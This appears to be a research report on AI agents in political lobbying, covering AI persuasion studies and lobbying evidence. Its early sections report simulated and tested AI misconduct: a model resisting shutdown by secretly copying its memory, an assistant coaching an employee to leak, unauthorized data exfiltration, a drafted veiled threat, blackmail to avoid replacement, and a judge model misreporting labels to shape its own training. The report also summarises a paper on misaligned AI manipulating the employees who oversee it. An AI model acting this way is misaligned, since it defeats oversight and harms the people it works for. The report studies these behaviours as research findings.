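Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior". The name fits because genies in stories grant wishes in ways the wisher never wanted. The agent had no grievance against the maintainer and, as far as AISI could tell, was only trying to finish the exercise.

### Why lobbying could bring this out

Someone who can refuse an agent's request can block its goal. If a polite request fails, the agent may try another way to get them to agree. Whether it only makes a better argument or also uses a false identity depends on its training, instructions and tools. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules.

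Many lobbying tasks are nearly impossible because policy seldom changes, so an agent told to secure a vote will often run out of legitimate things to try. It will also have a profile of the person in its way, because it needed one to write a good letter. It would therefore not have to search for material first, as a coding agent did with Shambaugh.

A sponsor can reduce the risk by ruling out methods as well as setting a goal. The charity could tell its agent to write only under the charity's name, to use only an official's public record and to stop after two unanswered emails. Such rules are easy to write, but agents don't always obey them. In one simulation based on the matplotlib incident, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had instructions to shut down gracefully when asked. It backed up its memory to a public page instead, and when the operator objected, it removed the visible request and made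 a secret copy. Limiting what the agent is able to do, such as by giving it no way to send email without approval, is safer than relying on instructions.

### Pressure in simulations

That simulation comes from *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic. The study follows Anthropic's earlier *Agentic Misalignment*, in which models placed in invented companies sometimes blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. At that time Anthropic had seen no such behaviour in real deployments, and it has since reported large improvements on the original blackmail tests.

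None of the four main case studies in the 2026 work involves unprompted blackmail. In the one closest to a pressure campaign, Claude Opus 4.5 played an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic, which was about to announce that its new model could withstand a known type of attack. The assistant found older files showing that the model had failed at a tenth of the claimed level. It raised the problem with the team and then with the company's leaders, who told it they were confident in the result.

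After the launch, the responsible manager resigned and the files vanished. The assistant tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked it. It then turned to a junior researcher called Jenny, who was frightened but sympathetic. The assistant gave her evidence, told her it might soon disappear, reminded her that other laboratories were relying on the false claim, and listed ways a human could get the information out. Jenny eventually posted a question that the assistant had helped word to look like routine curiosity.

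Nobody in the simulation had suggested a leak. Another AI model played all the human characters, with instructions never to hint at one. It is debatable whether the assistant manipulated Jenny, because its concern was legitimate, it warned her about the risk to her career, and it told her more than once that it would not ask her to take that risk. Lynch and colleagues object to the overall pattern, in which an agent that had lost its own ways to contact the outside worked through a person who had one. A junior civil servant with access to a minister's papers would be in much the same position as Jenny.

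The researchers could not measure how often coaching happens because they had no reliable automated way to score it. They did find that the agent itself sent confidential material outside the company without permission in nine of 260 runs across 13 models. In one further run, Gemini 3.1 Pro emailed a journalist, and in another, an older version of Grok, xAI's model, sent claims and internal test data to government contacts. Of these simulations, the Grok run came closest to an agent approaching officials on its own initiative.

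Models also helped apply pressure when a user wanted it. One user asked Gemini 3.1 Pro for help winning a fellow board member's vote, and then for confidential material about him. Gemini found a restricted personnel note and drafted a veiled threat, which it described as "entirely deniable". This case belongs with campaigns that a person orders, but pressuring a board member over a vote is uncomfortably similar to pressuring a legislator.

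Lynch and colleagues adjusted their scenarios until they found failures, so the results show that such failures are possible but don't measure how often they happen. Models may also behave better when they classify a scenario as a likely test. When researchers suppressed the internal signs of this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, its blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from zero to about 7%.

### Do models have aims of their own?

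In the coaching case, the assistant kept working against its employer's decision, which goes beyond choosing a bad method for a user's goal. A simpler experiment by Lynch and colleagues isolates this kind of motive. They asked models to judge whether another AI had followed its operator's instructions. The other AI had refused in all 18 transcripts, so the right answer was always "non-compliant". Ten of the refusals were over experiments meant to distress AI systems, and eight were over the surveillance of citizens.

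The researchers changed only what they told the judge about how they would use its answer. When told that a "non-compliant" label would help train future models not to refuse, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74% of the time, compared with 3% when told the label would have the opposite effect. With a stricter definition of compliance, it labeled 92% of cases correctly even when told that the correct label would help train future models not to refuse. Models from other developers gave wrong labels much less often, but the transcripts covered subjects on which Claude models tend to take a moral stand.

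So some models will misreport a fact to the people overseeing them to protect an outcome the models favour. But giving a false label takes only one word, which is far simpler than planning a campaign. Legislators also decide the issues at stake here, which are whether AI should refuse to help with surveillance and how companies should train it.

### Would such a system go after its overseers?

Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, argue that an agent would target people without being told to, at least inside an AI company. They define a misaligned system as one that pursues a goal contrary to those of its developers or users. Such a system can pursue any goal more easily without restrictions. Employees control those restrictions, and people are often the weakest part of a security system, so a misaligned system would have good reason to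 manipulate employees.

An agent could influence its targets in three ways. It could change their incentives with bribes or threats, persuade them with good arguments or by playing on their emotions, or deceive them, which includes leaving out facts they need. Some attacks would be quick, such as blackmail based on scattered public information. Others would take months, as the agent earned trust with useful work and then presented each safety rule as an obstacle to progress.

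The argument is about what a misaligned system would do, not how likely one is to exist. Dassanayake and colleagues cite a test of Claude Opus 4 as evidence that models would try. The model attempted blackmail in 84% of simulated scenarios where it faced replacement. Later models do much better on that test. But in the AISI incident, a model deceived real people without being told to, and the 2025 paper had no example of that.

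The paper is about employees and mentions regulators only in passing, so applying it to officials is an inference. The motive applies well to officials, though, because a regulator who can block a model's release, or a legislator who can require a pause in training, also controls what the system may do.

An agent would have much less opportunity to benefit from influencing a legislator than from influencing an employee. An employee talks to the system every day and may be able to widen its access in minutes. A legislator may never deal with it, and a law needs many people's agreement and months or years to take effect, by which time the company may have replaced the model. Lobbying would therefore make sense only for a system that cared about its successors or about AI in general. The labelling experiment is weak evidence that such preferences exist, but a misaligned system that wanted more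 freedom soon would do better to start with the engineer who manages its permissions.

Officials who use AI at work are an exception. If an adviser asks an assistant to summarise the evidence on a bill to regulate AI, the assistant could leave out the two studies most favourable to regulation. It can do this without a profile, a false identity or an unsolicited email, and the adviser may never notice. A system could also influence officials through its developer. Dassanayake and colleagues mention that it might encourage a company to treat regulators as adversaries. The company's human lobbyists would then convey the system's message to officials in good faith.

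Both of these possibilities are speculative. In the incidents and simulations described here, no agent lobbied a real official for its own ends, and AISI says there is no clear indication that activity like that seen in its test is happening outside testing. If an agent did write to a legislator for reasons of its own, the email would probably look like any other from an organisation with an interest in the bill. The legislator's office would assume a human was behind it, and for now would almost always be right.

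## How persuasive is AI, and does knowing the target help?

In text conversations, the best models change people's opinions more than expert human persuaders do. Giving a model personal information about its target has added little to this effect, less than one percentage point in the largest study. The evidence comes from members of the public, most of whom were paid to take part. None of the experiments set out to test politicians, their staff or civil servants, so any conclusion about officials is an inference.

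### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI, without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

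AI moved opinions about 13 points further than the control conversation did, compared with 4.7 points for ordinary members of the public, 6.9 for professional canvassers, 7.2 for the winners of a persuasion tournament and 8.3 for elite debaters. The debaters, who included four world champions, had picked the issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000.

Forty-three of the debaters then had two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. Their score rose to 9.7 points, an improvement small enough to be due to chance.

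The AI's main advantage seems to have been speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed version made about 12. Across humans and AI, the number of claims predicted persuasion closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also very poor at noticing their partner's false claims.

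The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus participants gave to Save the Children after a conversation. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence. Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

Most of these effects wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinions among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation. A lobbyist who won over an adviser in January would probably have to persuade them again before a vote in the autumn.

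Other teams have also found large effects. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

AI may be less persuasive when people have already taken sides. In experiments around recent elections, a chatbot moved Americans' support for presidential candidates by nearly four points out of 100, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. Those experiments used older models, so the comparison is loose. But a legislator with a public position on a bill may be more like a committed voter than like someone who has never thought about the policy.

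### Covert argument and manipulation

All of those conversations were openly about the issue. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to a biased assistant by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without revealing that this was its purpose. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

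Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users to sit through an argument.

That is good evidence about ordinary users, who may rarely bring up economic policy. An adviser drafting a briefing on the mining bill would raise the subject every day, so a biased assistant would have far more chances to argue.

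Manipulation, in the sense of getting around someone's reasoning, is a poor predictor of whether an attempt to influence them succeeds. The Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. One version of the model had instructions to pursue a hidden goal using manipulative tactics. Another also had a hidden goal but had instructions not to deceive or invent facts. A control group read one-sided information cards.

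On public policy, the first version used tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30.3% of its replies and the second in 8.8%. Both changed more minds than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. In the finance and health parts of the study, the instruction to manipulate helped on some measures. Beliefs changed less in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more in those that maligned another group. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

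A sponsor who wants to change an official's mind on policy therefore has little reason to ask for manipulation. A one-sided case that sounds reasonable seems to work about as well, and would be less embarrassing if it leaked.

### What personal data adds

The best-known evidence that personal data helps is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 people debated either a human or GPT-4 in short timed rounds, and some opponents received basic facts about the person they were debating. An earlier version, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), lists these facts as gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

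When GPT-4 had these facts, participants who debated it had 81.2% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's side than those who debated a human. The increase in the share of people who moved is smaller than 81.2%, because odds compare those who moved with those who didn't. For example, if 30% moved after debating a human, the odds would be 30 to 70, or 0.43. Raising them by 81.2% gives 0.78, which means about 44% of people moved.

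The figure also combines the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4 and the effect of adding personal data. Isolating the second effect requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the data. The journal article originally reported that difference as statistically significant, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, found an error in the calculation. The corrected estimate is 48.7% higher odds with the data, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher, so the data may have helped a great deal or not at all.

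*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a far larger study, found a small gain from personalisation. It tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. In the simplest form of personalisation, the model saw the participant's initial rating of the issue and their written explanation of it. Two other forms also used nine demographic and political facts about the participant, one to train the model and the other to pick the most promising of several draft replies.

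On average, personalisation added 0.43 points out of 100, and no method of personalising added more than 1 point. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.3 points over a basic instruction to be persuasive. Special training raised a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with one version of GPT-4o. A sponsor with limited resources would gain more from either the instruction or the training than from profiling the target.

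Studies of single written messages disagree about whether tailoring helps. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found, in tests on 1,788 people, that messages matched to a reader's psychological profile had more influence than unmatched ones. But *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which political messages tailored to up to nine personal attributes did no better than one well-written generic message.

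The newest direct test, *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026), produced mixed results. Participants read six appeals from cancer charities and divided a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Some appeals were personalised to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, some were generic, and some were written for a very different person. In the first experiment, with 658 people, personalised appeals raised no more than generic ones. In the second, with 642 people, a personalised appeal received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for a generic one.

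| Study | Personal data | Gain over the same kind of message without it |
|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues, as corrected | Six demographic and political facts | 48.7% higher odds of agreement, not statistically significant |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Opinion, reasons for it, and in some tests nine further facts | 0.43 points out of 100 |
| Matz and colleagues | Psychological profile | Significantly more influence |
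| Caffier and colleagues, first experiment | Age, gender, politics, religiosity | No significant gain in donations |
| Caffier and colleagues, second experiment | The same | 13.7% of the bonus against 11.1% |

### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement is probably due to chance. The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues had about 85 times as many participants as the study by Salvi and colleagues, and the smaller study's confidence interval is wide enough to include a very small gain. Caffier's two experiments used the same AI appeals and changed only the human-written ones, yet the gain from personalisation appeared in just one of them.

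The kind of data may also matter, since age and gender are weak clues to which argument someone will accept, and a personality profile may be a better one. A strong generic message also leaves less for personalization to improve. In a conversation, the model learns what the person cares about from their replies, so information supplied in advance may mostly repeat what they would reveal anyway. This would explain the small gain in conversations, but not why using nine attributes didn't improve a written message.

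Most of the personalisation experiments involved a single sitting. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice every day for five days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a summary of a long questionnaire, and a third had no personal information. Repeated use affected how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed more than personalisation did. The study was about advice, not persuasion, but it suggests that an agent could earn an adviser's trust mainly by continuing to be useful.

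A wrong profile can make an appeal less persuasive. In Caffier's second experiment, readers rated the AI's generic appeals 4.94 out of 7 for persuasiveness and correctly matched ones 4.93, but mismatched ones only 4.55. By this measure, profiling carried a risk and brought no benefit. The risk nearly disappeared when measured by donations, since mismatched appeals received 11.0% of the bonus, almost the same as generic ones. The mismatches were also extreme. For example, an older, religious, right-wing man might see an appeal written for a young, secular, left-wing woman. A profiling agent that gets one fact in fifteen wrong would rarely miss by that much unless it had profiled someone else with the same name.

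These experiments tested only whether personal data improves the wording of a message. A lobbyist also uses a profile to decide whom to approach, when, and through whom. No participant received an argument based on a factory in their constituency or a promise they had made in a speech. Those uses could add much more than 0.43 points, but the experiments did not measure them.

### From survey participants to officials

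Officials often know the subject. In the June 2026 study, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. This modest drop is in the AI's lead over humans, not its total effect. A trade adviser with ten years' experience would know more than almost anyone in the sample, would have heard many of the 37 claims before and might catch the false ones. But legislators vote on many bills outside their specialty, and on those they may be closer to an ordinary participant.

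Officials also expect people to lobby them. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations with AI about conspiracy theories, warning participants that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect. Their belief still fell by 9.1 points, though the estimate is uncertain enough that the warning could have reduced the effect by up to about six points. The warning also disclosed only the AI's intention, while an official usually wants to know who is paying. A reader who learns that a mining company commissioned the argument has a better reason to discount it.

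Access is probably a bigger obstacle than suspicion. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. Suppose an agent contacts 200 advisers. If one in 50 agrees to a long conversation and one in five of those changes their mind, the agent changes 0.8 minds on average. If it sends a short letter instead, half the advisers read it, and one in 50 readers changes their mind, the average is two. These invented numbers show how a much less persuasive message can change more minds by reaching more people.

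Staff also stand between the message and the decision-maker. An aide who reduces a long exchange to two lines for the committee's chair removes most of the claims that seem to make AI persuasive. This makes the aide the more realistic target, since aides have more time to read and may write the chair's briefing. Letters can still work without a conversation. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, a 200-word message moved opinion by about 7 points, and a conversation moved it 41% to 52% more. But the researchers paid the participants to read the message.

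Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is still no evidence of AI persuasion working outside studies. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also expects real influence to be harder to achieve than laboratory results suggest. This is a fair reading for mass campaigns, but the lack of evidence outside studies is weaker evidence about officials, because a campaign can influence them in private.

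### Changing a belief and changing a decision

An official can accept an argument and still vote the other way, because acting on it may mean defying a party leader or explaining a broken promise to voters. Survey participants face no such consequences when they move from 40 to 60 on a scale.

Even among the public, opinions and actions respond to different things. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to support one of eight real petitions. In the second of two experiments, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the researchers found no correlation between the two effects.

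Focusing on facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions. It was the least effective of eight ways to get signatures, though it still raised the share of people who signed by 16.2 points. A mixture of techniques, including emotional appeals and help with planning the next step, raised it by 23.7 points. The extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the petition, while opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported it.

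In the mining bill example, the two undecided committee members need reasons to support the bill. If the chair already supports it but has not scheduled a vote, more evidence about poisoned rivers may achieve little, and a workable date and a draft agenda might help more. The petition results support this distinction between persuading people and helping supporters act, but they can't be used to estimate how often such help would work here. Signing the petition took only a name and an email address, while scheduling the vote would take committee time and could use up a favour that the party's leaders owe the chair.

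## What does lobbying research say changes policy?

Most lobbying campaigns fail to change policy. The ones that succeed usually have allies inside government, and relationships and trust seem to matter more than well-made arguments from outsiders. An AI agent can produce arguments much more easily than it can build relationships. Nearly all of the research comes from the United States and predates AI agents, so applying it to them takes some inference.

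For decades political scientists struggled to show that lobbying influenced policy, though much of the public took it for granted. *How Lobbying Matters* (Garlick, Junk and Brown, 2025) reviews the newer studies that have shown this influence. Inside lobbying works through exchange, in which lobbyists trade money for access and influence, and through information, in which they tell officials things that change their positions. The review also covers the mobilisation of citizens and coalitions, much of which is outside lobbying.

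*Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices*, a study of lobbying for foreign clients, suggests why both routes exist. Legislators have little time and few staff, so they mostly see people who can offer electoral support or useful information, both of which they need to succeed.

### Why most campaigns fail

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner et al., 2009) followed 98 issues in Washington and found that 60% of lobbying campaigns failed to change policy, despite millions of dollars of spending. The main obstacle was a strong bias towards keeping existing policy. When advocates did win, policy tended to change a lot.

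Baumgartner and colleagues found that resources explained less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful lobbying efforts. The side with more high-level government officials working for it won 78% of the time, compared with 50% for the side with more campaign money from political action committees. Officials may prefer to join a side that already looks likely to win, so the 78% figure probably overstates how much they helped.

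Money may still matter despite these results. If both sides of a dispute have plenty of it, their spending may cancel out, and people with none may never get their issue discussed.

The bias towards existing policy also gives a covert campaign to block a decision better starting odds than a campaign to bring one about. In the mining bill example, the charity needs a vote, a majority and eventually a law, while the foreign government that owns the mines only needs the committee's chair to do nothing.

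Lobbying can be profitable even when it rarely succeeds, because so much money is at stake. In a 2016 study of energy bills in Congress, the economist Karam Kang estimated that lobbying spending had a very small effect on a bill's chance of passing but earned an average return of over 130%. Suppose a clause is worth $500 million to a company, and $200,000 of lobbying raises the clause's chance of passing by a tenth of a percentage point. The expected gain is $500,000, two and a half times the cost, though the change in the clause's chances is too small for anyone watching the bill to detect.

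### What donations buy

Groups tend to give money to politicians who agree with them, and politicians like to meet people who agree with them, so a link between donations and meetings does little to show that donations cause meetings. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) avoided this problem by running an experiment in the summer of 2013.

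CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, emailed the offices of 191 members of the US House of Representatives to request a meeting about a bill to ban a chemical. The visitors would always be local members of the group who had donated to political campaigns. A random third of the emails described them as donors, and the rest described them only as constituents. None of the emails named the donors or said which campaigns they had supported.

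| Most senior person offered | Described as constituents (127 offices) | Described as donors (64 offices) |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Member or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Member or any senior staff | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The visitors were about five times as likely to see the member or chief of staff when the email called them donors. This estimate rests on only eight offices in the donor group and three in the other, so the true ratio could be quite different, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance. Being called donors barely changed their odds of getting any meeting. Only nine legislators signed on to the bill during the study, at the same rate in both groups, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about policy, though its evidence about access is good.

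An agent could have written and sent all 191 emails, but the offices were responding to the visitors' status as donors, and an agent can't turn a dozen local people into donors.

Donors may have less of an advantage in local government. In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez used public records requests to test municipalities in five states and found no evidence that donors had greater access. But officials generally have a legal duty to answer such requests, so a mayor may still favour donors when choosing whom to meet.

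### Contacts and expertise

*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2010) found that when a US senator left office, the revenue generated by lobbyists who had worked for that senator fell by 24%. These lobbyists knew as much about policy as before but had lost a contact in power, so the fall reflects the value of their contacts rather than their knowledge. The drop was immediate and lasting, and larger if the senator had been senior or had sat on powerful committees. A column by Blanes i Vidal and colleagues on the same research gives the loss as 20%, or $177,000 a year.

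Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, studied the whole federal lobbying industry from 1999 to 2008, about 37,000 lobbyists. They counted a lobbyist as connected to a politician if the lobbyist had donated to the politician's campaign, and as a specialist if at least a quarter of the lobbyist's work, by value, was on the same issue every year. Clients paid 8% to 10% more when the team included someone with a relevant connection, and 3% to 5% more when it included a relevant specialist.

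Lobbyists also followed their contacts from one subject to another. When a politician moved from a health committee to a defence committee, for example, lobbyists connected to that politician became more likely to work on defence. A lobbyist selling only knowledge of health policy would have had no reason to switch.

About 26% of the specialist lobbyists connected to a given politician belonged to the opposing party, compared with about 17% of the non-specialists, which suggests that politicians are more willing to listen to an opponent who knows the subject. But specialists did not earn more when Congress became busier with their issue, because generalists began lobbying on it too. Expertise was apparently fairly easy to replace even before AI, and agents should make it easier.

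These studies measure what clients pay for, which may differ from what changes policy. Connections can also involve more than getting a meeting. Bertrand and colleagues think connected lobbyists may earn more because they know a politician's constituency well or because the politician trusts them. They quote John Boehner, a Republican congressman, who said in 2006 that many lobbyists were honest and others were not, and that without long-standing relationships "there is no way for us to tell the difference between the ...".

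If agents make expertise abundant, trusted contacts may become more valuable. Recent hiring is consistent with this but is very weak evidence for it. According to LegiStorm's *Revolving Door in Congress* (2026), a record 866 members of Congress and staff moved into lobbying in 2025, 60% more than in 2024. The number usually rises in the year after a presidential election, so the increase may have nothing to do with AI.

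Former officials can be valuable even if they never register as lobbyists. In *Shadow Lobbyists*, d’Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2020) found that a firm's lobbying revenue rose by 10% to 20% when former congressional officials joined it in unregistered roles.

### Does expert information change positions?

A lobbyist can get a meeting, explain a bill well and still have no effect. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer ran four experiments with three real lobbyists in two American state legislatures (*The Limits of Lobbying*, 2023).

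In the first experiment, a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues briefed randomly chosen legislators in person, each on four randomly chosen bills. He met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him. That group publicly supported 13.5% of the bills he was meant to cover, compared with 16.3% in the control group.

A staff member who worked for the legislature's veterans' caucus gave the same information to other legislators, who supported 26.7% of the bills. By chance, the staff member's list included more bills that were already popular. Adjusting for this reduces the estimated effect to about 4 percentage points, which could be due to chance. But an earlier experiment with the same staff member found an increase of about 5 points, so the effect may well be real.

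In the other three experiments, professional lobbyists for colleges emailed information to legislators and asked them to tweet their support for education funding. Hardly any did. The legislators who had received the information tweeted no more often than the control group, and in the last experiment nobody in either group tweeted.

With so few tweets, these three tests could easily have missed a small effect. All four experiments also took place after the bills' content was largely settled. Lobbyists may have more influence earlier, when someone is deciding what a bill should contain or whether to introduce it. Still, the emailed research sheet, which is close to what an agent would send, had no detectable effect.

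Camp and colleagues also cite an experiment in which lobbying legislative staff changed legislators' positions when the lobbyist took the staff member out to dinner, but not when the lobbyist made the same pitch in the capitol building. An AI agent could arrange such a dinner but would need a person to attend it.

Lobbyists may be able to influence policy without changing anyone's mind. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, Hall and Deardorff (2006) argue that lobbyists mainly give carefully chosen legislators information, political intelligence and labour, so that those legislators can do more of what they already wanted to do. Bertrand and colleagues cite an example from 2009, when lobbyists for the biotechnology company Genentech wrote all or part of the statements that more than a dozen members of Congress made on health care reform.

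If this theory is right, agents are more useful to lobbyists than the state experiments suggest, because agents can produce briefings and drafts more cheaply than anything else. A committee chair who already supports the mining bill might gladly accept a draft agenda from the charity. But the chair's staff can use AI too, and if their own assistant can write the agenda in two minutes, the charity's draft is much less useful to them.

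### Which official is worth persuading?

A lobbyist with access to several officials still has to choose which one to approach. *Persuasive lobbying and the value of connections* (Awad and Minaudier, 2025) models an interest group that has information about a reform and wants it to pass. One official, such as a committee chair, decides whether to hold a vote. The group can reveal its information publicly or show it to a single official, who may then endorse the reform.

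In this model, private access to an ordinary member is valuable only if the group can persuade the member and the member can persuade colleagues. A member who shares the group's views is easy to persuade, but colleagues in the middle may ignore an endorsement from someone so sympathetic. The value of access therefore rises as the member's views get closer to the group's, then drops to zero beyond a certain point.

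The chair is a special case because no vote happens without the chair's agreement. If the chair strongly disagrees with the group, no colleague's endorsement will be convincing enough, and the group's only chance may be to lobby the chair directly.

Awad and Minaudier compare private access with what the group could achieve in public, for example by testifying at a hearing. Private access sometimes adds no influence and can even reduce it. If one of the undecided committee members has a reputation as an environmentalist, the charity might do better to publish its water tests than to show them to that member privately.

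An agent could help with this choice, because the choice depends on the whole committee's views and voting records are a reasonable guide to those. However, the model assumes that officials can verify the group's information.

### What is a profile worth?

Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's 2011 theory of Bayesian persuasion offers a way to measure how much a profile of an official helps a lobbyist. In the theory, the lobbyist can choose how to test a claim but can't hide or falsify the result. The official knows how the test works and updates their beliefs correctly.

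Suppose an official thinks there is a 40% chance that a bill is good. The official will back the bill only if that figure reaches a threshold, which is equally likely to be 50% or 80%. A lobbyist wants the official's support whether the bill is good or bad.

The lobbyist commissions a study that always gives a favourable result for a good bill and sometimes gives one for a bad bill. If *f* is the share of bad bills that get a favourable result, the chance that a bill with a favourable result is good is:

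0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6*f*)

To make an official 50% confident that the bill is good, the lobbyist can set *f*, the chance of a favourable study when the bill is bad, as high as two-thirds. This lenient study is favourable 80% of the time, and the bill is bad in half of those cases. To make an official 80% confident, *f* can be no higher than one-sixth, and this stricter study is favourable only 50% of the time.

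| Lobbyist's choice | Wins if threshold is 50% | Wins if threshold is 80% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient study | 80% | 0% | 40% |
| Strict study | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Study chosen with an accurate profile | 80% | 50% | 65% |

A lobbyist who doesn't know the threshold does best with the strict study and wins half the time. One who knows the threshold wins 65% of the time on average, so the profile raises the win rate by 15 percentage points.

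The profile lets the lobbyist win more often by using weaker evidence with the official who is easier to convince. The whole gain comes from this official's added support for bad bills. In 100 cases, the official would back 40 good bills and 10 bad ones with the strict study, and 40 good bills and 40 bad ones with the lenient study.

An unreliable profile helps much less. A profile that identifies the threshold correctly 90% of the time adds 11 points, and one that is right 70% of the time adds three. Below 62.5%, the lobbyist does better to ignore the profile and use the strict study. Published tests of AI profiling offer little evidence on how well an agent could infer what it would take to convince a particular official.

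Officials also have reasons to mislead a profiler. In the example, an official who seems easy to convince gets weaker evidence, so officials benefit from seeming demanding. *Learning by Lobbying* (2025), a theoretical paper, describes a similar incentive for politicians to appear less aligned with a lobby than they are. The incentive is strongest for politicians in secure positions, who also receive more favourable treatment. An agent that takes a politician's speeches at face value could therefore overestimate how hard the politician is to win over. Lobbyists learn more about a politician over time, so an accurate profile should be most useful early in a career, when an agent also has the least to read.

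The 15 points depend on the official being able to trust how the lobbyist produced the evidence. If the lobbyist can run ten studies and show only the best, a favourable result is weak evidence, and an official who knows this will stay at 40% and refuse, whatever the profile contains. If the official wrongly trusts a forged study, the lobbyist can win every time, and again the threshold makes no difference. A forger would gain more from a profile showing whose work the official accepts without checking.

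### What agents make cheap

| Input | With an agent | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Cheap | Officials can get it from their own assistants |
| Drafting | Cheap | Most useful to officials who already agree |
| Timing | Cheap where agendas are public | Leaders often settle schedules in private |
| Covering many small decisions | Much cheaper | Each official still has to pay attention |
| Access | Still scarce | An official's day has a fixed number of hours |
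| Trust | Still scarce | It takes time to earn and one lie can destroy it |
| Money | Still scarce | An agent can suggest a donation, but a person has to fund it |
| Votes | Still scarce | They belong to real constituents, though fake letters and comments can imitate them |

If AI agents make competent briefings easier to write, officials' attention could become scarcer. An office that receives briefings from ten times as many groups, with the same staff, has to ignore more of them and may rely more on people it already knows. A small charity could then write as well as a large company and still find it harder to get a meeting.

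The biggest change is probably that agents could lobby on many small decisions. Suppose a company faces 1,000 minor public decisions a year, each worth $20,000 to it, and a good submission raises the chance of the outcome it wants by one percentage point. Each submission is then worth $200 on average. If a lobbyist charges $2,000 to write one, the company won't hire the lobbyist. If an agent can write one for $20, the company can file all 1,000, change about ten decisions, and gain $180,000 a year after costs.

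These numbers are invented, and the one-point effect may be too high given the results in state legislatures. But the calculation shows how agents could change policy without being more persuasive than a human lobbyist. The ten changed decisions would be hard for anyone to find among the other 990. If opponents also used agents, some of the effect would cancel out, but many small matters may have no organised opponent.

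### Where contacts and money matter least

Lobbying seems most likely to change obscure regulations. Dwidar and Thomas (2024), in *The Limits of the Revolving Door*, attribute over 90% of US law to federal agencies and report that lobbyists have increasingly turned to these agencies as Congress has lost capacity. They argue that a "steep learning curve" keeps many groups from influencing agencies, and that hiring former agency officials gives groups an advantage.

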